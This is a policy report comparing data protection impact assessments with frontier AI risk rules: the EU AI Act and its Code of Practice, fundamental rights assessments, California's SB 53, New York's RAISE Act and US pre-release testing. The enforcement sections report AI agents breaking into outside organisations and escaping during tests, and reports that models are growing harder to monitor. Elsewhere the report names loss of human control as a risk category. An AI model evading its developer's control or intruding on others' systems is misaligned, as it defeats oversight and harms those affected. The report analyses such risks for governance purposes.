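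### How researchers have studied DPIAs

For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals in 17 countries between February and April 2025, for about an hour each on average. Most were lawyers, consultants, privacy engineers and data protection officers, and 19 worked in Europe. Wairimu and colleagues found the participants through their own contacts and referrals, so the group probably takes privacy more seriously than most organisations do. Participants described their own work, and nobody checked their accounts. Wairimu and colleagues do not claim that the results represent the profession.

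*Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten, 2023) compared focus groups from January 2018, four months before the GDPR took effect, with others from November 2019 to find out what the law had changed. Sixteen outside professionals attended the first workshop. Six consultants, two data protection officers and two academics took part in the second round, and only some of them had attended the first. Differences between the rounds may therefore reflect the change in participants. The study also had no comparison group unaffected by the GDPR.

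*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29 anonymous responses to an online survey from spring 2025. Most respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

The EDPS examined DPIAs more directly, by reading them. It asked 72 EU bodies for their latest DPIAs and received 79, according to García Sánchez, who presented preliminary results in November 2024. This is the only evidence here in which someone other than the writers judged a whole set of DPIAs, but it includes none from companies.

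The review by Iwaya and colleagues covers 45 older studies, 30 of which report original research. Many of these describe their methods too briefly to show how many people the researchers interviewed or how they analysed the answers.

| Study | Does a DPIA exist? | Is it good? | Did the design change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| García Sánchez: 79 DPIAs | Counts for EU bodies | A regulator's judgement | No evidence |
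| Hansen and colleagues: 29 survey answers | Numbers per organisation | Respondents' ratings of their own work | No evidence |
| Wairimu and colleagues: 26 interviews | Individual accounts | Participants' opinions | Individual accounts, no count |
| Zarrabi and colleagues: two rounds of focus groups | No evidence | Opinions of templates and training | No evidence |
| Iwaya and colleagues: 45 studies | Conflicting accounts | Practitioners' accounts | Accounts of success and failure, no rate |

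### Do organisations write DPIAs?

EU bodies had completed 17 DPIAs by the EDPS's 2020 survey and 242 by its 2024 survey. The legal duty to do them is the obvious reason for the increase, although repeated questions from the regulator may have helped.

Yet 31 of the 72 bodies told the EDPS that they had never done a DPIA, or had none that its request covered. They did not necessarily break the law, because a small agency may have no high-risk processing. To calculate a compliance rate, the EDPS would also have to know how many plans needed a DPIA but never got one.

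Some projects avoid assessment at the screening stage. One professional whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed warned against simply asking staff whether a project uses personal data, because they can answer "no" and skip the assessment. A question about names or fingerprints is harder to answer wrongly. A screening form for AI models would have the same weakness if it asked whether a model was dangerous instead of what the model could do.

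### Are the DPIAs any good?

The EDPS found that 37 of the 79 DPIAs did not adequately assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, which is the main purpose of a DPIA. Some bodies had assessed other risks instead, and many relied too heavily on information security. Many DPIAs contained numerical scores with no explanation of how the authors had reached them. One referred to "possible measures" but named none. Fifteen lacked the minimum content on necessity and proportionality, usually because they covered only necessity.

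These results are more worrying because the EDPS had asked for DPIAs after which the organisation decided not to consult it. In nearly half of the cases it read, an EU body had not properly assessed the risk before deciding that it did not need the regulator, though that decision depends on the risk. The EDPS did not rescore the risks, so nobody knows how many of these plans were dangerous.

People who work on DPIAs have a better opinion of them. Of the 29 respondents to the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 28 rated their organisation's DPIAs as acceptable, good or very good. They worked for different organisations from those the EDPS examined, and their DPIAs may have been better. But 12 of the 26 professionals interviewed in 2025 had no explicit standard for deciding whether a DPIA was good enough, and a high rating means little without one. One interviewee, an American privacy engineer,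 said that without testing it was very hard to know whether the answers in an assessment were accurate.

Organisations seldom follow an established method. Fourteen of the 26 interviewees used methods they had developed themselves, for their own organisation or for clients. Nine in ten survey respondents worked from a text template, often a homemade one. Zarrabi and colleagues concluded from their focus groups that manuals and templates were useful mainly for demonstrating compliance, and less so for thinking about data protection or putting it into practice. Participants found likelihood especially hard to judge, and one consultant described the estimates as "finger in the wind".

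The EDPS's reading of finished DPIAs suggests that the design of the form matters. The best DPIAs came from checklists with full written instructions and examples, particularly where the author had to give a reason for each ticked box. García Sánchez gives no figures for this comparison, but it is based on the documents themselves rather than on opinions of templates. It also fits the focus groups' complaint, since a form that accepts a tick without an explanation gives the person filling it in little reason to think.

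Organisations rarely consult the people whose data they use. Only three of the 79 DPIAs recorded that the organisation had consulted these people's representatives. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed this, 11 said that organisations rarely or never involved the people affected. The reasons they mentioned were cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no need to ask. Six interviewees consulted an employee council, which makes sense for a system that monitors staff, but a council can tell a company little about its customers.

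Most interviewees also lacked a method for weighing one goal against another. A company training an AI model may want more personal data to make the model accurate and fair, while the GDPR requires it to collect no more than it needs. Nine of the 25 who discussed such conflicts said they assessed them. Seven left the decision to the company, including a consultant who considered it "up to the company to decide". If a company doesn't record its reasons for settling a conflict, a regulator has no reasoning to challenge.

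### Do plans change?

Wairimu and colleagues' interview guide included a question about whether an assessment had led to changes in the system, but their paper gives individual examples rather than a count of the answers. One participant would stop a project whose overall risk was too high, and another blocks activities that are too risky. At a third organisation, projects can go ahead while staff are still putting safeguards in place, and management accepts the remaining risk in the meantime.

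Timing limits what an assessment can change. Several participants said that organisations treat the DPIA as an afterthought, carrying it out when the design is already hard to alter. Practitioners in the older studies made the same complaint, saying that an assessment is of little use once an organisation has fixed the design and spent most of the money.

When an assessment leads an organisation to promise a safeguard, somebody has to check that it keeps the promise. Of the eleven interviewees who discussed how they verify safeguards, six followed up themselves and one had negotiated the right to send in independent auditors. The other four could see little or nothing of what happened afterwards, or took no part in checking. A DPIA can also list a safeguard that the product no longer has, as Snap's did with its warning to users.

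Organisations are also inconsistent about updating DPIAs. In the survey, 17 of the 29 respondents said their organisation reviews a DPIA after a change to the processing, and two said it never reviews them. Hansen and colleagues argue that, on a strict reading of the GDPR, organisations that do not review after such a change are breaking the law. A less strict reading is possible, because the duty applies when the risk changes and many changes to processing are harmless, but an organisation can hardly tell which ones are harmless without checking. One consultant told Wairimu and colleagues that clients think of a DPIA as finished and tend to forget about it.

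Outsiders can rarely check for themselves, because only two of the 29 respondents said their organisation publishes its DPIAs. Twelve said theirs shares DPIAs with outside parties on request, but this helps only those who know that a DPIA exists.

The EDPB's draft template could eventually produce better evidence, because organisations would mark how far they had implemented each safeguard and, as Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* explains, link it to a particular risk. A regulator could collect the form for the same projects before launch and a year later, and count how many planned safeguards the organisations had implemented. It would also need to inspect some of the systems, because organisations fill in the form themselves.

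### Has anyone measured the harm avoided?

None of these studies measures whether DPIAs reduce harm to people. The 30 original studies in the review by Iwaya and colleagues are case studies, interviews, focus groups, surveys and similar work, which cannot show what would have happened without a DPIA. The review predates the latest studies, but in 2026 Wairimu and colleagues still described strong evidence of tangible benefits as scarce. The closest evidence still comes from research on planning duties in other fields, such as pollution prevention.

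Researchers might be able to study the effects of DPIAs by comparing countries. If one supervisory authority's list requires a DPIA for a certain type of app and a neighbouring country's list does not, they could compare complaints and data breaches involving such apps in the two countries. But a company that has carried out a DPIA may notice and report more breaches, which would make DPIAs look harmful. Many companies in the second country would also write a DPIA, because the general high-risk test still applies to them.

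Lawmakers cannot make such comparisons for AI catastrophes that have never happened. They would have to judge an assessment by earlier evidence, such as whether it found dangers that outside testers also found and whether the provider then changed the model or its release.

### Why assessments turn into paperwork

Legal scholars such as Ari Waldman use the term "symbolic compliance" for when an organisation adopts the outward forms of obeying a law but carries on much as before. A duty to "assess the risks" is vague, so busy organisations turn it into tasks they can finish and prove they have done, such as filling in a form, taking a training course and getting a signature. Managers then judge staff on whether they have completed these tasks. Overstretched regulators also check for the form, because that is much faster than investigating a system, and over time both organisations and regulators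 come to treat the completed form as compliance.

Older research gives this account some support. Iwaya and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan's study of US government agencies, which linked ceremonial assessments to external mandates. An organisation under such a mandate may adopt assessments to appear legitimate while changing its practices and priorities as little as possible. Other practitioners described assessments that end up "on a shelf" and serve only as a number to report.

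A data protection officer in the 2019 focus groups, giving an example from schools, described clicking through the compulsory training in ten minutes. The officer added that after a data breach, a school could protect its reputation and finances by blaming the employee, on the grounds that it had trained that person. The training record could therefore protect the school even if the employee had learned nothing.

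Assessors have a personal reason to go along with this, because their income depends on the organisation whose plans they examine, whether they are employees or consultants. In the review, one practitioner describes how clients rejected recommendations and how the final drafting grew tense as the wording came to hide the main problems, so that critics could make less use of the report. Publishing assessments, which many privacy experts recommend, could strengthen the temptation to hide problems.

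Adding more assessments could make the problem worse. The EU AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, a duty that overlaps with the DPIA. Only five of the 26 interviewees said they had done such an assessment. One of them called it "just one more thing to do" and warned of assessment fatigue. Several others suggested building the fundamental rights assessment on the DPIA to save time and money. Another interviewee welcomed the additional duties, saying that people who work in IT are "extremely reluctant" to do the right thing without them.

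Poor DPIAs could result from a lack of time or understanding as well as from symbolic compliance. When Hansen and colleagues asked respondents to name up to three main challenges, 79% chose the complexity of the data processing and 59% a lack of time. A conscientious team that has two days to describe a system it barely understands will produce a thin document. More time and training would help that team, but would do little for a company that wants the document to be thin. The regulators whom FRA interviewed also blamed poor understanding, but none of these studies can separate its effect from that of a lack of will.

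### What routine assessments can build

Even a routine assessment may do some good over time, because the organisation has to keep records, employ people who can write the assessment, and get used to asking its questions. Hansen and colleagues think part of the DPIA's potential is that it can foster a culture of data protection, in which staff value handling data carefully and don't treat it only as a legal duty.

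The interviews offer some support for this. Eight participants said that DPIAs let an organisation see what it is doing with data and where the risks are. An American consultant considered this the main benefit, because managers of large organisations often do not know what is happening inside them. Six said that DPIAs make staff more aware of data protection. But people who do DPIAs for a living have an incentive to think them worthwhile, and awareness protects people only if staff act on it. Zarrabi and colleagues found that by late 2019, people better understood that data protection was necessary, but not what they themselves had to do about it.

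Good records have clearer benefits. About a third of survey respondents use other DPIAs to identify risks, and four in ten use them to find safeguards. An organisation with many DPIAs can build a list of common risks so that the next team doesn't start from nothing. A DPIA can also settle which department has to fix each problem. And as the Snap case shows, a record is useful to a regulator even if nobody inside the organisation read it carefully.

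People should also get better at DPIAs with practice. In 2019 the same data protection officer told colleagues who felt lost that "in five years' time, this will all come naturally to you". Five years later, most of the survey respondents rated their organisation's DPIAs as good or very good, but more than half of the interviewees still used their own methods, and nearly half had no explicit test of quality.

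### What carries over to AI companies

These studies cover privacy work in ordinary organisations, not frontier AI developers' assessments of their own models, so any lesson for those developers is an inference.

Some of these problems should be smaller for frontier AI companies. These companies employ many people who understand their models and know how to run tests, so they are much less likely than a school to misunderstand what a risk assessment is for. There are also few enough of them that a regulator could read every assessment, and journalists, researchers and rivals follow them closely. Some already publish more than organisations normally reveal about their DPIAs, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports.

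Whether an AI risk assessment changed anything should also be easier to find out. A provider can measure how much its model helps with a dangerous task, add a safeguard, and run the same test again. An outside tester can repeat both measurements. A privacy officer who proposes better staff training has no equally direct way to show that it worked.

An AI company has much the same incentives, however. Its assessors work for the business that wants to launch the model, and a delay could cost it far more than a late chatbot would cost a hospital. Expertise doesn't remove this pressure, and can help a team write a more convincing defence of a bad decision. Public attention gives the company a reason to be careful, but also a reason to write its reports with critics and lawyers in mind.

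Late assessment is a particular danger. A provider that first assesses a finished model can still add filters or restrict access. Otherwise it is like an organisation that starts its DPIA after building the system, but with much more money at stake.

Complicated systems are also hard to understand for people with strong technical skills. Most of the survey respondents had years of experience and still named complexity as a main challenge, so Hansen and colleagues suspected that the cause lies more in the systems than in a lack of expertise. Frontier models are even harder to understand, including for the people who build them.

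Organisations further down the supply chain are unlikely to make up for a provider's weak assessment. One interviewee said that an organisation using an AI system may be unable to fix the risks it finds, because the provider has so much more power. Another said that vendors often write deliberately vague privacy assessments, which makes it difficult to hold the vendors to anything.

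## Which AI rules already work like a DPIA, and where do they differ?

EU law already requires providers of the most capable AI models to assess severe risks. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, they must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article states these duties in a few lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

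Article 27 of the same law requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the assessment most closely derived from the DPIA. The FRIA therefore covers uses such as credit scoring, not the development of frontier models. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

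| | DPIA | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | FRIA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing likely to put people at high risk | A model with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | Certain deployers' first use of a high-risk AI system | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million |
| Required content | Description, necessity and proportionality, risks, safeguards | Description, test results, risk estimates, safeguards, reasons for going ahead | Planned use, people affected, possible harms, human oversight, response if harm occurs | A general framework, and a summary of each new model's risk assessment |
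| Who judges the risk acceptable | The controller | The provider, by criteria it sets in advance | The deployer, with no set test | The developer, by thresholds it publishes |
| When the regulator sees it | On request, or before the start if residual risk is high | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Once the deployer has finished it | On publication, at the latest at release |
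| Standstill | None explicit, but consultation can take 14 weeks | None | None | None |
| Publication | Not required | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Public bodies put a summary in an EU database | Required, with redactions |
| Updating | When the risk changes | When the reasons for accepting the risk weaken, and usually every six months for the most capable models | When the information goes out of date | Framework yearly; a new report for each new or substantially changed model |
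| Highest fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Left to national law | $1 million per violation |

### Counting operations

A controller decides whether it needs a DPIA by judging whether its plans are likely to create a high risk. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model starts by counting the operations used to train it. The Act presumes that the model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

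A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan the computing power for a large training run well in advance, so this notice can arrive long before the model is ready. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

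For severe risks, this trigger has a clear advantage over "likely to result in a high risk" because the size of a training run doesn't depend on how optimistic the provider is about its safeguards. The hospital with the triage chatbot, by contrast, could avoid its regulator by lowering its final score by a point. An outsider with access to the company's records could also check the size of the run.

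However, the number of training operations is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a model with a dangerous skill takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and better methods halve that number every year. Two years later, another company could train a model with the same skill using 5 × 10^24 operations, and the presumption would not cover it. The Commission could still designate that model, but it would first have to find out about it.

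The threshold can also catch too many models. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, also consider capabilities, or make it easier for providers to contest the presumption. If it does none of these, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could receive the same mass of routine paperwork that led the EU to abandon general notification in data protection.

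### What a provider has to work out

A provider that signs the Code first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for managing the risks of its models. The framework contains the provider's risk acceptance criteria, which it sets in advance to decide what level of risk is acceptable. For each major risk, the provider defines measurable tiers, at least one of which its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far.

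A provider might define a tier for cyberattacks as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If tests show that a new model can do this, the framework should already specify the safeguards the model needs. A DPIA has no equivalent step. The hospital chose 9 as its cut-off for high risk, but the GDPR did not require it to set a cut-off in advance or explain its choice.

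The provider then identifies the risks of the particular model. The Code names four that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The GDPR has no compulsory list of harms, so the hospital could have overlooked bad medical advice in its DPIA, whereas a frontier provider that left out biological weapons would be breaking its commitment. The list can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of, so the Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

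To analyse each risk, the provider gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. This is much more demanding than most DPIAs, where assessors often rely on their own judgement. The provider must try to bring out the model's full abilities during testing, because a model that performs badly with poor instructions may do much better with good ones. It must also normally involve independent outside testers, and explain why if it doesn't.

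Under the Code, a provider can still express its final estimate of a risk as a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". It could therefore run months of tests and then reduce the results to the kind of entry the ICO criticised in Snap's early DPIAs.

If the provider finds the risks unacceptable, it must not go ahead. It adds safeguards or restricts the model, and then repeats the assessment. This rule is firmer than the GDPR's, which requires a controller with a high residual risk to consult a regulator but does not itself prohibit the plan. Yet the provider writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them. It could set a risk tier so high that no model would reach it for years, and then truthfully report that its model was below it. The AI Office can object, because the provider must justify its criteria, but the Code sets no limit on expected deaths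 or on the probability of a disaster.

The Code tries to limit the influence of people who want to launch a model. A large provider can satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility by, among other things, assigning an executive to monitor systemic risk, provided that executive doesn't also run research or product development. The GDPR similarly protects data protection officers from conflicts of interest, though both the officer and the executive still work for the company.

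### What the Model Report contains

The provider sets out its results in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report's descriptions of the model, the risks and the safeguards correspond to three of the four parts of a DPIA, but nothing corresponds to the fourth, the necessity test. The Code is also weaker on consulting the people affected, since it mentions surveys and community consultations only as possible ways to gather information.

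In other respects the report goes well beyond a DPIA. The provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a provider that argues its model is safe because it can't carry out a long series of laboratory tasks by itself should list new software tools that would let the model do so as a reason to reconsider. The GDPR only requires a controller to review its DPIA when the risk changes, and leaves the controller to notice the change.

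The provider also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and what new abilities it expects. A regulator could use this to prepare, which a data protection authority can rarely do.

For each relevant test, the provider includes at least five random samples of what the testers asked and how the model responded. This lets officials read some of the evidence themselves, but five samples are very few. If a model gave dangerous help in 1% of its answers, five random samples would include at least one of those answers only about 5% of the time. The provider must also add any other samples that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for more, but officials may not think to do so if they don't suspect a problem.

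### A report on launch day

Suppose a provider plans to release its first model with systemic risk on Monday 1 March 2027. Under the Code, it must complete its general framework by 15 February and give the AI Office access to it within five business days, by 22 February. The Model Report is due by the release. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report as late as 22 March, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release.

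The AI Office might therefore have a week before the launch to read the company's general plans, but no time to read about the model. The Code's wording lets the provider submit the report on the model on the day of release, although the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the rule as a report "prior to release".

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can take up to fourteen weeks to examine a plan, but only if the controller admits that the risk is still high, and few do. The AI Office, by contrast, is supposed to receive a report on every model with systemic risk, whatever the provider concludes, but it has no set period in which to examine the report before the public can use the model. It may therefore discover a danger that the provider underestimated only after the model is in use.

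After release, the provider keeps monitoring how people use the model. It must update the report when its reasons for accepting the risk weaken. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the provider must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it normally sends an updated report at least every six months. The GDPR has no such deadline. Providers must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure and within five if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

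The public sees much less, because a provider publishes summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The provider first decides what is necessary.

These details bind only companies that sign the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55, but it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Like the GDPR's freedom of method, this flexibility will make assessments harder for a regulator to compare.

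### The fundamental rights impact assessment

If the hospital is public, its chatbot would probably need a FRIA as well as a DPIA, because the AI Act counts systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. The FRIA duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

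Before first using the chatbot, the hospital would have to describe how it will use the chatbot, for how long and how often. It would list the groups of people the chatbot could affect and the harms they might suffer. It would also explain how nurses will oversee the chatbot and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain.

Much of this would already be in the hospital's DPIA, so *Article 27* lets a deployer refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. A combined document can still be long. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from dpdenxarxa.cat, a Catalan website for data protection officers, runs to 64 pages.

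The FRIA improves on the DPIA in two ways that matter for AI. It covers everyone the system's use is likely to affect, not just the people whose data the organisation processes. The deployer must also report the results to the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products obey the law. The authority would therefore learn about the chatbot whatever risk score the hospital gave it.

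But the authority has no duty to reply, and the hospital doesn't have to wait for it to do so. Article 27 also doesn't expressly require the hospital to assess whether the system is necessary, so a hospital could fill in every part without explaining why it needed a chatbot instead of more nurses.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission announced a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office wrote it with help from FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, and asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try it on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final questionnaire, whereas the EDPB's DPIA template is optional.

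Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) set out key elements for a model template more than two years before the Commission's draft. Deployers must comply with the FRIA requirement from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the AI Act first provided, so nobody yet knows whether FRIAs will be any better than DPIAs.

The Commission has separately given EU-funded AI researchers a method for assessing effects on rights. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, gives no numerical scores and doesn't average across rights. Several small risks to privacy therefore can't lower the rating of a serious risk of discrimination.

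### Why the FRIA misses catastrophic risks

A FRIA assesses how a particular organisation plans to use an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan as examples of high-risk uses. A frontier provider isn't doing any of these when it trains a general-purpose model, so it doesn't need a FRIA for the model.

Assessments by deployers may not cover the people who cause a catastrophe. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack on a water supply will not assess the effect on fundamental rights. If a model escapes its developer's control before release, there may be no deployer yet to do an assessment.

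A careful deployer couldn't do much about such dangers either. Like Snap with OpenAI's model, the hospital would know little about the model behind its chatbot. Even if the hospital discovered that the model could design a virus, it could only stop using the model, and everyone else would still have access.

Article 27 also exempts high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as those that help run water, gas or electricity supplies. Of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, this is the one where a single failure could most easily harm a very large number of people. Other parts of the Act still apply to these systems, but the exemption shows that the FRIA is far from a general assessment of disasters. It serves the worthwhile but different aim of protecting individuals from unfair or harmful decisions.

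### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know things that a company leaves out of its reports.

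Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, only some developers of the most advanced models received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others.

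A signatory's framework and Model Report should already cover most of these subjects. Some of the companies may not have signed the Code, or may not yet have had to report on older models. Otherwise, the requests suggest that the AI Office wanted more detail than the reports gave, or evidence that the companies followed the practices they described.

If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to respond. It can also evaluate a model itself or demand specific safety measures. On 11 September, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection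 with specific incidents.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission later asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

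Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of early December, the Commission had not announced any decision that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken Article 55.

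The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers such activity. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. Courts may eventually have to reconcile the two provisions.

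In the early record, a regulator did ask questions without waiting for a company to declare its own risk high, but its questions about the incidents came after the harm. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which campaign on AI policy, object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they call for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

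That will require staff, and the chairs of the Code's safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They said the EU would need to recruit faster and compete harder for technical experts. Data protection authorities already struggle to keep specialists, and AI companies can pay far more than most of the firms that hire from those authorities.

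### California and New York

SB 53 relies more on public disclosure than on supervision. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

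The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. This definition is much more precise than the GDPR's "high risk", but it would not cover 60 deaths that a model contributed to in 60 unrelated incidents.

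A company under SB 53 still decides how much risk to accept. The state doesn't approve the assessment, and the company may release the model the same day it publishes the assessment. Outsiders can read what the company chose to do and hold it to that, which they can rarely do with a DPIA, though the law lets the company make redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and national security.

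California's rules also cover models before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The EU has no equally explicit duty, which is one reason lawyers can argue over whether the AI Act covers tests. California's quarterly summaries could still arrive long after a dangerous experiment.

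SB 53's fines are small for the companies involved. A developer with $20 billion of annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million under the AI Act, but at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, or about 26 minutes of its revenue. SB 53's effect therefore depends mainly on reputation, the threat of lawsuits and what whistleblowers reveal.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's approach, and the amendments removed the prohibition.

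The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and can be fined up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

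The abandoned prohibition would have given a court, rather than the developer, the final say on risk. The court could have found a release unreasonable even if the developer had followed its own framework perfectly. Under the amended law, as under SB 53, it is easier to criticise a developer for a weak framework than to stop it from releasing a model.

### Access before release in Washington

The US federal government has instead asked to see the models themselves. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

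Testing a model directly avoids a basic weakness of the DPIA, which is that the regulator mostly reads what the company has written. Officials can try to make the model help with a cyberattack instead of relying on the provider's account of whether it would. The thirty-day period is much shorter than the GDPR's fourteen weeks, but the EU Code doesn't guarantee the AI Office any such period.

People still disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the result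 amounts to licensing in practice.

The argument is persuasive where it concerns power. A company that has seen a rival lose its best models for nearly three weeks will think hard before it refuses a request for access, whatever the order's terms. The AI Office can also order a model off the market, but it had announced no such order by early December 2026. European data protection law has had a similar effect in one country, Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI in 2023 to stop processing the data of people in the country. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks.

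The arrangement lacks much of what normally makes licensing fair and predictable. Licence applicants usually know which standard they must meet, when to expect a decision and how to appeal. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, developers can't tell which test results would delay a launch, and the public can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

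## Can the DPIA's way of scoring risk handle catastrophic harm?

A provider or government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release has to tell large risks from small ones. In a DPIA, organisations usually do this by rating each risk's severity and likelihood. The fictional hospital could use these ratings to see that bad medical advice deserved more attention than an outage. The ratings work much worse for catastrophes. Data protection law leaves many catastrophes out of the assessment, and the scores can misrank the rest.

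### Harms outside the law's scope

The GDPR requires organisations to assess risks to people's "rights and freedoms" but doesn't define such a risk. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, infer a definition from the rest of the regulation. They take it to mean a possible negative consequence for individuals of processing personal data. The consequence can involve any fundamental right and can be as grave as death. In one of their examples, taken from a court case, a company owner feared that a register of company owners would expose him and his family to kidnapping.

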